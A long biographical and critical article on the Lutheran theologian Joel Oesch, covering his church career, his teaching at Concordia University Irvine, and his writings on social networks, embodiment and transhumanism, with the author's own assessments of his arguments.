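# Joel Oesch: Career and Writings on Technology and Transhumanism

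## Education, church work and the post at Concordia University Irvine

Joel Oesch is a Lutheran theologian who writes about how digital technology affects people's understanding of themselves. He is professor of theology at Concordia University Irvine, a church university in Southern California, and directs its graduate programs in theology. Readers outside his church are most likely to come across him as a critic of transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to change human nature, for example to live far longer or think far better. Oesch's own description emphasizes the wish to use technology to overcome the limits of the body. It comes from a 2015 blog post that survives as Concordia University Irvine's *Transhumanism 101*.

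Oesch's publications are an article from 2013, a book from 2017, another article from 2018 and a second book, *Crossing Wires*, from 2020. He published them all after spending most of a decade working in congregations, largely with young people.

The dates here come from Concordia University Irvine's faculty profile, *Joel Oesch*. Oesch earned a B.A. at Concordia Irvine in 1997 and went straight into church work, first as Director of Christian Education at St. Mark Lutheran in Kaneohe, Hawaii (1997–2001), then as Minister of Youth and Education at Bethany Lutheran in Austin, Texas (2001–2006). He earned a Master of Divinity (M.Div.) at Yale in 2009, joined the Irvine faculty in 2012 and completed a Ph.D. at Concordia Seminary, St. Louis, in 2015. For about three years, he taught theology students while finishing his dissertation on online social networks. The profile doesn't cover the years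 between Yale and Irvine. He was probably studying for the doctorate in St. Louis, but the university doesn't say when he began it.

### The Missouri Synod and the office of DCE

Apart from Yale, the schools in Oesch's career all belong to the Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod (LCMS), a conservative national Lutheran church body in the United States. Its members often describe their outlook as "confessional", meaning that they hold to the statements of faith Lutherans drew up in the sixteenth century.

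The LCMS has both universities and seminaries. Most of the universities are named Concordia. One of Irvine's sister schools, Concordia University, St. Paul, calls itself "a university of The Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod" in its *CSP Magazine Winter 2026* (2026), and Irvine has the same relationship to the church. These are general universities, and Irvine teaches nursing, business and education as well as theology. The two seminaries are graduate schools that mainly train pastors. They are Concordia Seminary in St. Louis, where Oesch took his doctorate, and Concordia Theological Seminary in Fort Wayne, Indiana. Some future pastors also study at Irvine, but a theologian at a Concordia university mostly teaches people who will not become pastors.

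Nor does everyone who works for an LCMS congregation. A Director of Christian Education (DCE) runs teaching and youth work in a congregation and holds an office distinct from that of pastor. Dean R. Hansen, in *Together*, a collection on preparing such workers, dates their training in the LCMS to 1959. The formal definition, which appears in Lutheran Life's *Supporting Church Workers*, is a "synodically certified, called, and commissioned lifespan educational leader". That is a mouthful, but each word has a fairly exact meaning:

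- Certification is the church's confirmation that the worker has finished the training. It requires a year-long internship after the coursework, as Mickey Curl, a DCE intern for 2025–26, explained to the congregation she had joined.
- A call is a formal invitation to serve in a particular place.
- Commissioning is the rite that admits someone to a church office other than the pastor's. A pastor receives ordination instead.
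- "Lifespan" means that the work is not only with teenagers. Rebecca Duport, who heads the DCE program at Irvine and graduated there a year after Oesch, has worked with children, families and older adults as well as youth.

The university's short biography credits Oesch with ten years as a DCE, but the dated list adds up to about nine. He held that title for four years in Hawaii and spent the other five as "Minister of Youth and Education", which looks like one congregation's name for much the same job. The figure of ten probably comes from counting every calendar year from 1997 to 2006.

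Oesch has an M.Div., but it is unclear whether he is also an ordained pastor. Future ministers in American Protestant churches usually take this degree, and Michael Middendorf, a colleague at Irvine, calls his own "my pastor's degree". But people also take it for other reasons, and LCMS pastors normally train at one of the church's two seminaries. According to Concordia University Irvine's *Christ College Faculty*, every full-time teacher with an M.Div. except Oesch earned it at one of those two.

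Titles don't settle Oesch's church status either. The faculty page lists Steven Mueller and Jonathan Ruehs as "Rev." but not Oesch, and it also omits the title for Middendorf and David Loy, both former parish pastors. The university's biography doesn't mention ordination or commissioning. A DCE is by definition a commissioned worker, so Oesch very probably held that status in Hawaii. It is unclear whether he still holds it, since the biography gives no current church status.

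### The post in Christ College

Oesch teaches in Christ College, the university's school of theology. The name can be confusing because the whole university was once called Christ College Irvine, and older colleagues list their degrees under that name. Christ College now includes the theologians, biblical linguists and several philosophers, along with the programs that prepare students for church careers such as director of Christian education (DCE) and Lutheran school teacher.

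Sources differ on Oesch's rank. The university lists him as "Professor of Theology" from 2012 onwards, but a 2015 podcast page and the 2017 book both give associate professor. American universities usually promote their teachers from assistant to associate to full professor, and it would be unusual to start as a full professor three years before finishing a doctorate. Some faculty profiles list each rank separately, but others don't. Loy's gives only "Professor, 2011 – Present", while *David Loy CV* shows that he was appointed assistant professor in 2011 and promoted to associate in 2015 and full professor in 2019. Most likely, Oesch arrived in 2012 and became a full professor at a later date that his profile omits.

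The profile also dates his directorship of graduate studies from 2012, and the same caution applies. He certainly had the job by September 2016, when the podcast Virtue in the Wasteland (2016) had him as a guest and introduced him as the person who oversees the M.A. program.

His listed teaching fits that role. Only one course, REL 375 (The American Religious Landscape), is for undergraduates, and judging by its title, it surveys religious groups in the United States. The rest are graduate courses: THL 590 (Guided Readings), THL 591 (Colloquium), and THL 595 and 596 (Thesis I and II). In American graduate schools, "guided readings" usually means that a student works through a set of books under one professor's direction, and a colloquium is a discussion seminar.

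Most of the theologians at Irvine also list the readings and thesis courses, so the faculty evidently share the supervision. Loy's CV lists supervising M.A. theses among his duties. Oesch is the only full-time teacher who lists the colloquium.

None of these titles mentions technology, but a guided reading or a thesis can be about almost anything, so the course list is a poor guide to the subject of his books. His stated research interests are closer to it: contemporary culture, the writings of Dietrich Bonhoeffer (the German Lutheran theologian whom the Nazis executed in 1945), and "embodied theology", Oesch's name for theology that treats the physical body as essential to being human and to Christian community. Embodied theology connects his work on social networks with his work on transhumanism.

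### The Crosswise Institute

Oesch's university job connects most clearly with his writing through the Crosswise Institute, a program for high school students that he leads as executive director. According to Concordia University Irvine's *Crosswise Leadership*, the program aims to have students "think critically and biblically about trending cultural topics". Its main activity has been a residential week on campus each summer. The Lilly Endowment, a private foundation in Indianapolis that supports religion, education and community development, funds it.

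The profile dates the directorship from 2014, but Concordia University Irvine did not announce the Lilly money until November 2015, in *Lilly Endowment Inc. Grant Helps Southern California University Start Youth Theology Institute* (2015). The grant was worth more than $540,000 over four years, and Irvine was one of 82 private universities to receive one. The announcement described an "Institute for Theology and Culture" that would open in summer 2017 and did not use the name Crosswise. The funder, age group and launch year all match, so this is almost certainly the same project under an earlier name. If so, 2014 may mark the start of planning, and there was no summer program to direct until 2017.

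Under the 2015 plan, speakers were to introduce students to careers as pastors, directors of Christian education, parish musicians and Lutheran teachers, acquaint them with Lutheran theology, and apply that theology to current issues. Mary Scott, then the university's provost, gave technology, refugees and immigration as examples.

Technology came first. The theme in 2017 was transhumanism, and the event's web page, Concordia University Irvine's *What is Transhumanism?*, used Oesch's blog to explain the term. The speakers included a Lutheran pastor, a church historian and Jesse Rice, the author of a book on Facebook and community. They also included Zoltan Istvan, a prominent transhumanist who had run for president in 2016. This seems to me the most telling detail about the program

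A church event for teenagers could easily have described transhumanism without inviting anyone who believes in it. On the last day, Virtue in the Wasteland (2017) recorded an episode in front of the students about transhumanism, the future economy and the careers likely to survive automation.

Later summers covered a wider range of themes. The 2018 theme was the relationship between brains, biology and beliefs, according to Concordia University Irvine's *2018 Crosswise Summer Experience Highlights*. Concordia University Irvine's *Crosswise Summer Experience* (2019) lists relationships as the next theme, with the Yale theologian Miroslav Volf and the biologist Nathan Lents among the speakers. The 2020 program was to be about politics and voting, but the organizers cancelled it because of COVID-19, according to Concordia University Irvine's *Crosswise Summer Experience* (2020). The 2023 theme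 was truth and the news, and the June 2024 program returned to technology with four days on artificial intelligence.

The format stayed much the same. Invited speakers address everyone, professors from Christ College lead small discussion groups, and there is daily worship. Some years include a trip to the beach or a baseball game. According to Concordia University Irvine's *Crosswise Summer Experience* page for 2024, the organizers promise parents "a confessional Lutheran perspective" but expect students to come from many denominations and many of them to reach different conclusions.

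Oesch and Daniel Deen, a philosopher of science at Irvine, also host a podcast under the same name, Crosswise 30. In the first episode, which the university posted in 2020 as *Failure to Communicate*, they talked about the night in October 2020 when Donald Trump and Joe Biden held separate town halls instead of a second debate.

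## Online social networks: the 2013 article and the dissertation

Oesch's interest in digital technology began with Facebook and a question about mission work. *Working the Harvest in Digital Fields*, the earliest publication that Concordia University Irvine lists for him, appeared in May 2013 in Missio Apostolica, a Lutheran missions journal. According to the author note, he had left church work for graduate school to study theology and "post-modern culture", and was looking for a Lutheran way to evaluate online social networks. These networks were also the subject of the dissertation he finished two years later.

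Oesch's interest in online social networks predates the 2013 article. He cites "The Ethics of Facebook", an online presentation that he dates to February 2011, before he joined the Irvine faculty. The citation is in a note to his argument that a profile shows only the qualities its owner wants others to see, which makes it a kind of personal brand.

In the article, Oesch defines an online social network (OSN) as any website or application for forming and keeping voluntary social ties. This definition covers chat rooms, Twitter, Pinterest, discussion boards and groups of people who play video games together, but he writes mostly about Facebook, which had passed a billion users in October 2012, and about Millennials, whom he defines as Americans born between 1980 and 2000.

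### The charge of dualism

Christian tradition connects the apostles with particular regions, such as Andrew with the Black Sea and Thomas with India. Oesch begins by asking whether the "ends of the earth" to which Jesus sent them now include cyberspace. He then treats the internet like any other mission field, where a missionary has to ask what the place is like and what the church's task there is. Missionaries who neglect the first question will be hard to understand and may cause lasting offense, and they forget why they came if they neglect the second.

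Oesch found no agreement on what the digital world is like. The futurist Ray Kurzweil looked forward to a time with no clear line between humans and computers. Shane Hipps, a theologian, thought that online contact made people less inclined to meet in person, and the writer Nicholas Carr argued that the internet was weakening people's ability to concentrate for long. Oesch takes the warnings seriously but considers the main problem theological. In his view, Christians receive their identity from God but compose one for themselves on Facebook.

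Mind-body dualism is the belief that the mind is the real person and the body is inferior or dispensable. The classic Christian example is Gnosticism, a name for several religious movements of the first centuries AD. In Oesch's account, Gnostics sought salvation by rising above the body through special knowledge (*gnosis*). Irenaeus and other early Christian teachers rejected this because they believed that having a body is part of being human.

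Oesch compares Facebook use with the view that knowledge matters and the body does not, which implies that people can have real community as minds alone. He thinks users of online networks drift toward the same conclusion because they can keep up relationships without ever being in the same room. They also choose an image to represent themselves, and it may not resemble them. Oesch calls the result a "shadow self", which the user controls completely. When people start to base their identity on this self instead of on God's word, he expects deception, anonymity and eventually narcissism. He concludes that Millennials are "sliding into mind-body dualism", despite the American obsession with the sexualized body.

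Oesch credits David O. Berger with seeing this likeness earlier. Berger wrote about "cybergnosticism" in 1999, several years before Facebook. But it is only a likeness, and the article offers little evidence that Millennials had come to think less of their bodies. Carr's book is about attention, and the passage from Hipps is only an assertion. The "shadow self" also fits Facebook poorly, because people there mostly use their own names and post photographs of their own faces. People who worry about looking good in a photograph may be vain, but they are still thinking about their bodies. The obsession with sexualized bodies, which Oesch treats as an exception, looks to me more like evidence against his argument.

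The point about identity doesn't depend on any of this, because someone can care far too much about a carefully edited profile without having a view on whether bodies matter.

### A marketplace and a garden

Oesch thinks that part of the church's task, preaching and giving the sacraments, never changes. In Lutheran teaching, the sacraments are rites in which God gives grace through physical things such as water, bread and wine. But he thinks a congregation can change how it approaches its neighbors. His model is the council in Acts 15, where the leaders of the Jerusalem church heard from Paul and Barnabas what was happening among non-Jewish converts and gave up the conviction that Jewish believers ranked above these converts.

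A church that wants above all to be relevant may adapt too much by moving entirely online, with internet worship and late-night chat rooms for spiritual discussion. Oesch mentions Church of Fools, an early experiment in which visitors steered cartoon characters into the pews and had them raise their hands. He objects that such a church has accepted a definition of community in which bodily presence is optional.

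He is equally critical of neo-Luddism, the rejection of new technology as such. He argues that a church that dismisses online networks as a social cancer overlooks their benefits to health care, communication and politics, and that outsiders will see it as a relic.

Oesch suggests that Christians think of a network as a marketplace. People go to a market to exchange goods and information, not to find out who they are. A congregation can likewise use Facebook to spread news, find volunteers, keep in touch over long distances and even, "to a reasonable degree", play. It can also learn online who needs help, but Oesch says this approach "cannot pick up a shovel." He considers the most fundamental limitation to be that no one can receive the Lord's Supper through a network, since Lutherans receive it by eating and drinking.

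He ends the argument with three rules, which in plainer words are:

1. Use networks to help people form relationships in person, and not as a substitute for those relationships.
2. Use them to gather people and resources for the sake of an "authentic, sacramental community".
3. Challenge any digital technology that people use to replace the biblical view of who they are, especially the belief that they are creatures.

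The marketplace comparison fits poorly with Oesch's own definition. If the purpose of an OSN is to form and keep social ties, a congregation that treats it as a market is using it for something else. A church's Facebook page can work well as a notice board, but the advice leaves out the main thing people wanted from Facebook, which was contact with one another.

In his practical example, a congregation turns a small part of its land into a community vegetable garden, where neighbors who care about the environment work beside members who see themselves as stewards of God's creation. The gardeners can go online to compare plot designs, find out how much sun heirloom tomatoes need and ask how to keep pests away, but they get to know each other in the garden. The church neither asks anyone to give up Facebook nor scolds them for using it.

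Another Lutheran writer, Sarah Guldalian, gave different advice in the next article in the same journal. Guldalian, a Millennial who produced evangelism programs for Lutheran Hour Ministries, told readers to take "the virtual route over one-on-one communication" if they wanted to connect with her generation. But she also thought that living in a mainly virtual world left many Millennials feeling alone.

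### The dissertation and Bonhoeffer's marks of community

The 2013 rules cover how a congregation should use a network, but they are less help in deciding whether a group of people who know each other online is a community at all. Oesch (2015) took up that question in his 264-page dissertation, *More Than a Pretty Face*. He wrote it in practical theology, the branch of theology concerned with what churches and their ministers do, with Glenn Nielsen as his advisor. Concordia Seminary dates the degree to March 2015.

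Oesch argues that the body matters because of three Christian beliefs, which he calls pillars. The first is that humans are limited but redeemed creatures. A creature with a body can be in only one place at a time, and it gets tired and dies. Oesch doesn't regard these limits as defects for technology to repair. In the 2013 article he had already argued that people need each other because they are limited, and that other people also limit a person's wish for power over them.

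The second pillar is that a Christian's sacramental life is wholly embodied. At the Lord's Supper, people hear the words, see the bread broken, smell and taste the wine and feel the food in their mouths. The third is the resurrection of the dead. In *Embodied Living in the Age of Excarnation* (2018), Oesch insists that the Christian hope is for God to raise the body itself, not for the soul to leave the body and go to heaven, as many people imagine. If God means people to have bodies forever, the body can't be just a container for the soul.

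Most Lutherans would accept this, though non-Christians would have no particular reason to. Even for Lutherans, it settles less about Facebook than one might expect, since the telephone also leaves out most of the body and few churches object to it. To get from the value of the body to a judgment on social networks, Oesch needs an account of what makes a group of people a community, which he takes from Dietrich Bonhoeffer.

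Bonhoeffer trained pastors at an illegal seminary for the part of the German Protestant church that resisted Nazi control, and he described their shared life in *Life Together*. In 2018, Oesch quoted a passage from that book in which Bonhoeffer tells believers not to be ashamed of longing for the physical presence of other Christians. The dissertation draws a larger theory from Bonhoeffer, in which a person is both bodily and communal. On this view, nobody can be a Christian apart from the community or understand being a creature without respecting the body. Oesch finds three essential features of Christian community in Bonhoeffer: depth, local bondedness and reciprocal trust. He uses them to judge whether other groups, especially online ones, are communities too.

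The abstract lists these marks without defining them, but their ordinary meanings are enough to apply them to Facebook. The judgments here are illustrative and may not match Oesch's.

- Depth presumably means that people know each other well, faults included. Most Facebook contacts would fail, for the reason Oesch gave in 2013: they see what the user has chosen to show. Two old friends, though, can write to each other there as frankly as anywhere else.
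- Local bondedness ties people to a place and to whoever else happens to live there. Facebook as a whole has no location. A Facebook group for one parish or one street does have local ties, but only because the parish or street had them already.
- Reciprocal trust means that people rely on each other and know it. On Facebook both sides have to accept a friendship, but either can end it with a click and owes the other no explanation.

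Facebook could therefore do reasonably well on depth and trust in favorable cases and still fail on locality. A critic might fairly complain that no purely online group can pass a test that requires locality. Oesch could answer that he didn't invent the locality mark to exclude Facebook, since it follows from older beliefs about creatures and sacraments. That is a good reply to a fellow Lutheran, but it won't persuade many others.

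Other readers of Bonhoeffer have reached harsher conclusions. *RE-MEMBERING CHRIST-AS-COMMUNITY* (2026), a paper for the November meeting of the American Academy of Religion, draws on him to argue that virtual church is "disembodied, discarnate, superficial, and illusory". It still allows that the Holy Spirit may be at work online.

Pickwick Publications published the dissertation as a book, *More Than a Pretty Face*, in July 2017. The publisher says it takes a middle course between neo-Luddism and "the uncritical embrace of all things digital", as the 2013 article does. The chapter list is on Barnes & Noble's e-book page, which wrongly names Franz Arnold as the author. One forty-page chapter is on Bonhoeffer, and the longest chapter, at about sixty pages, is on the search for community in virtual spaces. All three endorsements on the publisher's page come from theologians at Irvine or Concordia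 Seminary, so they reveal little about what readers elsewhere thought of the book.

### Paul's letters and the defense of online community

The apostle Paul's example complicates the view that Christian community is closely tied to physical presence. He taught, encouraged and scolded distant churches by letter, and he wrote to the Romans before he had visited them. People can communicate at a distance and still prefer to meet, and readers don't generally conclude from Paul's letters that he thought bodies were dispensable.

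If so, Oesch's charge makes more sense as a claim about habit, that people who spend years on networks gradually care less about being together in person. It can't be that using a network implies dualism. His 2013 wording, that networks "subtly reinforce" dualism, fits the claim about habit. But that claim needs evidence of how users change over time, and Oesch offers little. In 2018 he cited a survey by the health insurer Cigna to show that young people were unusually lonely, but conceded in a note that social media was only one of many related factors. In any case, loneliness is a strange symptom of dualism, since lonely people presumably miss company, which suggests that they don't think they can do without it.

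Deanna Thompson, a Lutheran theologian at St. Olaf College in Minnesota, used Paul's letters to defend online community in *The Virtual Body of Christ in a Suffering World* (2016), published a year after Oesch finished his dissertation. Paul describes the church as the "body of Christ," and Thompson argues that this body has always been partly virtual, because Paul kept up his ties with distant churches through letters and envoys. She defended the argument against other theologians in Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* (2017) and the exchanges that follow it.

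Thompson had been a skeptic herself until she learned that she had stage IV cancer. For months she could hardly speak in full sentences about what was happening to her, but she could write about it in updates on CaringBridge, a website that connects seriously ill people with friends and family. She told people there that she was afraid of dying, so their prayers and help suited her situation better. Her local church had given her a prayer shawl on the day of the diagnosis, and as the news spread online, five more arrived from congregations across the country.

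This case is hard to reconcile with the idea of the shadow self. Visitors could see that Thompson was physically weak, but she showed them the rest online. Her experience shows that someone can be more candid online than in person, though we can't generalize from one unusual case to how most people behave on Facebook.

The Christian Century's review of Thompson's book stresses how clearly she sees the limits of life online. She points out that nobody could have rubbed her feet, cooked her family's dinner or driven her to appointments over the internet. She wants virtual practices "augmenting rather than replacing" in-person ones, which is very close to Oesch's first rule. Other Christians have reached much the same principle, and one of the criteria for social media in Day1's *Online and embodied* is that new media should deepen embodied relationships.

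The distinction between aiding and replacing physical ties also gives Oesch a good answer about Paul. Paul wrote to groups that already met in person, and he often hoped to join them. He told the Thessalonians that he prayed night and day to see them again. Richard Gaillardetz, a Catholic theologian at Boston College, similarly argues in the Syndicate symposium that absence and longing marked Paul's bond with his churches, whereas online contact can seem better than meeting because it spares people the awkwardness and burdens of physical presence. His argument has some merit, although many people who follow a distant friend online also miss that friend.

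Katherine Schmidt, a theologian at Molloy College, raises a more difficult problem for Oesch, although she was responding to Thompson. She doubts that churches should have to live up to an ideal of close relationships. In her view, most members of a congregation have a few close friends there and know the others only slightly. If depth is an essential mark of community, many ordinary churches will struggle to qualify. Thompson found that she knew more about the joys and sorrows of fellow members she followed online than about most of those she knew only from church. A fair test would compare actual online networks with actual congregations rather than with the one in *Life Together*.

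Oesch's distinction is also less clear for people who are too ill to attend church. An online service doesn't replace anything they could otherwise have had, and it may do little to help them meet anyone. Gaillardetz would treat it as a "pastoral accommodation", like the televised mass for sick Catholics, which the church permits but does not make the normal way to worship. Oesch could accept this without giving up any of his three rules.

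Oesch and Thompson disagree about the sacraments. Thompson places virtual and physical presence on a continuum and infers that people can receive sacraments virtually. Oesch says in his 2013 article that a network by definition can't lead anyone to receive Christ's body and blood. They differ over what a sacrament requires, so evidence about how people use Facebook won't settle the disagreement. Oesch is less sure about preaching. In 2018 he wrote that the church would have to work out whether people can truly proclaim and hear God's word in virtual spaces.

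The charge of dualism is much easier to support against people who openly say that a person could do without a body. Oesch discusses them in the last chapter of his book, a fourteen-page chapter on the Singularity, which is a predicted burst of technological progress. Kurzweil believes that people will be able to upload their minds to computers after it happens.

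## The turn to transhumanism: the 2015 podcast and the 2018 article

Oesch's 2013 article mentioned Kurzweil only briefly, citing his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as an example of optimism about computers, and soon returned to discussing Facebook. Oesch's March 2015 dissertation abstract doesn't mention transhumanism. By September of that year he was writing about it on a blog and talking about it on the podcast *Virtue in the Wasteland*. Mallinson (2015), in *More Human than Human*, introduced the interview on September 24 and told readers that the blog was "currently addressing H+", the usual abbreviation for transhumanism.

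Oesch may have turned to transhumanism more gradually than these dates suggest. The last chapter of his 2017 book is "Looking Toward the Singularity". If the dissertation already contained that chapter, he was working on the subject before he received his doctorate. The dissertation's abstract could easily have left out such a short chapter.

### Fishing for Leviathan

Oesch called the blog Fishing for Leviathan, probably after the passage in Job where God asks whether Job can catch the sea monster with a hook. When Oesch returned to Virtue in the Wasteland in 2016 to discuss technology and sexuality, the podcast described the blog as one on "embodiment and spirituality in our technological age". Concordia University Irvine linked to three of the blog's essays from the web page for its 2017 Crosswise event, one each on super-longevity, super-intelligence and super-wellbeing, the three aims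 that Oesch and Mallinson also discussed on the podcast. The same page links to a video primer that divides transhumanism in the same way, so the scheme isn't unique to Oesch.

Super-longevity means living far longer than people do now, perhaps without any fixed end. In the first essay, which Concordia University Irvine hosts, Oesch describes two routes to it. Medicine might repair age-related damage to cells, or people might leave their bodies and upload their minds to computers. According to Virtue in the Wasteland's notes for the 2015 episode, mind uploading "may come true".

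Oesch admits that the prospect "scares the hell out of me", but he doesn't object to longer life as such. He thinks the medical route looks worth pursuing at first glance, because nobody welcomes cancer or Alzheimer's. As in his earlier work, he objects to treating human limits as defects. He adds that these limits make empathy possible and that a community learns through them to value its weakest members.

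Most of these limits would survive a very long life. A woman of three hundred would still be in one place at a time, misjudge her friends and depend on other people's skills. The argument depends on death, and Oesch does write that "Life means something because death awaits us." But he writes in the next sentence that life means infinitely more because there is life after death. A Christian who expects to live forever can't easily maintain that endless life would be meaningless. Oesch's better argument is that people need saving from sin and a longer life leaves them just as sinful. That is consistent, but it implies that super-longevity is irrelevant to salvation rather than harmful.

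Superintelligence includes both machines that think better than people and people with technologically improved brains. In 2018, Oesch took two forms of it from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. A "speed" superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but many times faster, and a "quality" superintelligence is vastly smarter. He left out the third form on the EA Forum's list, collective superintelligence, in which many lesser minds work together, though it bears most directly on his interest in community.

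The Singularity also belongs under this heading. In *What Is Super About Super Intelligence?*, Trudeau traces the idea to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 predicted machines that would surpass human intelligence and then rapidly improve themselves, with consequences nobody could foresee. Oesch follows Kurzweil and defines the Singularity more loosely, as extremely fast technological progress that ever-faster computers make possible. Kurzweil expects it by 2045, according to The Guardian's *God in the Machine*.

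Uploading is a separate prediction, because machines could overtake people without anyone learning how to copy a mind. Even a perfect copy might be a different person from the original.

The last aim, super-wellbeing, is lasting happiness through drugs or genetic change. Its best-known advocate is the British philosopher David Pearce. In *Happily Ever After*, Huberman (2020) quotes his hope that technology will "eliminate aversive experience from the living world". Oesch responds in the essay that survives as Concordia University Irvine's *Happiness and its Malcontents*. He argues that hedonism turns into narcissism even when it starts from altruism, and that manufactured happiness would hide the truth from people. He compares this to having tea on the train tracks when a train left the last station nine minutes ago.

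Narcissism is an odd charge against someone who wants to end suffering for every creature that can feel it. The train is a better objection, but only if happy people stop noticing danger, and many don't.

Oesch's harder problem is deciding which interventions are acceptable. HedWeb, the website he cites for Pearce, describes possibilities ranging from gene therapy for chronic low mood to enhancing happiness without limit. Oesch regards easing pain after an accident as uncontroversial, but he lists depression, along with heartache and empathy, as "humanity at its most precious". He presumably doesn't want doctors to stop treating depression, but the essay doesn't explain why treatment is acceptable and Pearce's project isn't.

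### Excarnation

Oesch put these ideas into academic form in "Embodied Living in the Age of Excarnation", published in fall 2018. A chapter in the 2017 book has a similar title, so the article probably grew out of it. He opens with a tourist in Melbourne who walked off a pier while reading Facebook. She couldn't swim, and she was still holding her phone when rescuers reached her.

Excarnation is the Catholic philosopher Charles Taylor's word for "the steady disembodying of spiritual life". Taylor means that religion depends less on what people do with their bodies and more on what goes on in their heads. Oesch expands the definition to say that communal life is also becoming disembodied and is moving into "the device" as well as the head, so the word applies to people who have never belonged to a church. He contrasts excarnation, which turns flesh into an image, with incarnation, the Christian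 belief that God became flesh in Jesus.

He acknowledges the change and says he isn't analyzing Taylor's book, but the change is a large one. Taylor was describing a long development in Western Christianity that was well under way centuries before the smartphone. Much of it was the work of religious reformers who distrusted ritual. Protestants were among them, which Oesch, as a Lutheran, might have considered.

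Oesch's own examples are recent and include pornography and high school football. He says fewer boys are trying out for football because they feel they know the game from playing it on a console. Fear of concussion is an obvious rival explanation, and it would mean that the boys' families take bodies seriously.

### Three pictures of the human being

Before turning to transhumanism, Oesch sets out three older metaphors for the human being. He thinks each implies a view of flourishing, or what it means for a human life to go well.

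In the ancient world, people saw themselves as creatures between the gods and nature. The gods might send a good harvest or a flood, while nature brought threats such as wild animals and thorns. People believed they flourished by avoiding divine anger, usually through sacrifice and ritual, and by living in some harmony with the land. The Greeks saw the same division within each person, with godlike reason above animal appetites. Oesch prefers the biblical account, in which God makes human beings, including their bodies, good from the start.

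The second picture, after Darwin, is of the human being as an evolved animal and nothing more. Oesch infers that such an animal flourishes by adapting, surviving and spreading its genes, so strength becomes the chief virtue. He presents Nietzsche as a faithful follower of Darwin who drew this conclusion. But Nietzsche criticized Darwin by name and thought living things seek power more than survival. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the biology, because Darwin's theory explains how people came to have their desires but leaves open which ones they should act on.

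Oesch uses Peter Singer, the Princeton philosopher best known for defending animals, as his modern example. Oesch says Singer makes "almost no distinction in moral status between a human infant and a chicken" and regards anything that favors human dignity over other animals as speciesism. He cites pages of *Practical Ethics* in which Singer asks whether parents and doctors may ever end the life of a severely disabled newborn.

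The first half of this summary is blunt but has a basis. Singer holds that the wrongness of killing depends heavily on whether the victim is aware of itself as existing over time and can want to go on living. Newborns lack this awareness, so he thinks killing one is not in itself as wrong as killing an older child or an adult. He doesn't think being human changes this. But he gives other reasons to protect infants, above all their parents' love, and he would allow exceptions only under strict conditions.

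The second half is wrong. Singer defines speciesism as giving less weight to a being's interests merely because of its species. By that definition, someone who would save a woman before a chicken because she has plans and knows she has a future is not a speciesist. Singer is also a counterexample to the link between evolution and strength, since he accepts Darwin's account completely and has spent his career telling the strong to do more for animals and the poor.

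Oesch takes the third picture, the human being as machine, from the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie (1709–1751). La Mettrie thought that people and animals were made of the same stuff and that what others called the soul was a set of physical processes. A machine does well when all its parts run smoothly, so on this view human flourishing means efficiency. Oesch grants that the metaphor is useful in science, where it encourages researchers to ask what each part does.

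### From the machine to the upload

Oesch believes that transhumanism updates La Mettrie's view of the human being as a machine. The machine becomes a computer, with the body as hardware and the mind as software, and the body's only remaining use is "to protect the program of the mind". He calls this a slight change, but I think it is a large one. La Mettrie denied that there was anything in a person apart from the body, so in his view there was nothing to upload. A mind that can move between computers, as software can, is much closer to the separable soul that La Mettrie rejected and to the dualism that Oesch attacked in 2013.

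Seeing people as machines doesn't by itself lead to transhumanism, either. Someone can believe that the heart is a pump and the brain a kind of computer and still be content with seventy or eighty good years. A transhumanist must also believe that more life or more intelligence would be better, and that changing human nature is an acceptable way to get it. Those are value judgments, which don't follow from any description of how the body works.

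Some transhumanists are religious. In *Religion and Superintelligence* (2015), Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, writes that "Transhumanism is not atheism". A discussion paper from ISCAST (2025), an Australian society for Christianity and science, devotes a chapter to Christian transhumanism and includes an argument that Christianity and transhumanism need each other. In *Transhumanism*, Winyard (2020) finds the movement's idea of salvation far from the Bible's, but says its followers range from secular to openly religious.

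Oesch knows that such Christians exist, though he considers them few. He concedes that the three aims resemble Christian hopes for eternal life, full understanding and a world without tears. His first reply is that transhumanism has no purpose beyond this world, only the instruction to be "better". This argument works against secular transhumanists but not against Cannon, who can take a purpose from religion. His second, stronger reply is that Christians expect God to restore human beings to what they were meant to be, whereas transhumanists want to add abilities that people never had.

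Oesch asks readers who feel the attraction to imagine that an eye doctor offers to replace one of their eyes with a robotic one that looks the same and sees perfectly at a hundred yards. The operation takes two hours and doesn't hurt, and the government pays for it. He asks whether they would accept, and what they would say if the eye could see a thousand yards, or in the dark, or through walls.

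He has tried this in churches and universities, and most people balk at some point. Some fear they would misuse the eye to spy on others. Others wonder how many such parts a person could have and still be human. Oesch takes their reluctance as a sign that they don't really believe people are machines. He may be right, but a convinced materialist would worry about privacy just as much. People may also dislike the thought of a surgeon removing a healthy eye.

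Not all transhumanists want to leave the body behind. Oesch separates Kurzweil from thinkers he calls tamer, such as Max More, who would keep the body and improve it. He also discusses Aubrey de Grey, who works on therapies to reverse aging. Oesch answers that none of them treats the body as an essential gift from God. That is true, but "excarnation" suggests leaving the body, which is a strange way to describe an effort to keep bodies healthy for centuries.

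### The answer from the creed

Oesch's alternative follows the Christian creed, which speaks in turn of the Father who creates, the Son who redeems and the Holy Spirit who makes people holy. He connects each with one support of human identity:

- The Father gives vocation, a purpose to live for. Adam and Eve had work to do in the garden, and Christians serve God through jobs, families and other duties. Oesch thinks this helps to explain why unemployment hurts people so deeply.
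- The Son confirms embodiment, because God took on a human body. The three pillars of the dissertation (creatureliness, the sacraments and resurrection) all reappear under this heading, together with the incarnation.
- The Spirit creates the church-community. Nobody can baptize himself, and Oesch follows Bonhoeffer in holding that Christians need to hear God's promise from someone else.

He argues that all three are necessary because a Christian without community has no one to speak the word of forgiveness to him, a Christian without vocation is an actor looking for a story, and the church drifts into Gnosticism without the body.

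A reader who doesn't accept the creed has little reason to accept the framework, since each support rests on something God has done. Oesch was writing mainly for readers who do accept the creed. The editors of the *Concordia Theological Journal* (2018) describe its purpose as discussion "within the tradition of Confessional Lutheranism", and Oesch offers the framework as a teaching aid for laypeople and theologians.

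Oesch also argues that neither La Mettrie nor the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who finds human distinctiveness in flexible cooperation with strangers, can explain why a human body has dignity whether it is strong or weak. This is his best argument for readers who don't share his theology. Many secular accounts base dignity on reason or self-awareness, and newborns and people with severe dementia have less of both, which suggests that they have less dignity. Singer accepts this conclusion. Readers who can't accept it have a reason to look for another account, but the argument alone doesn't give them a reason to choose the Lutheran one.

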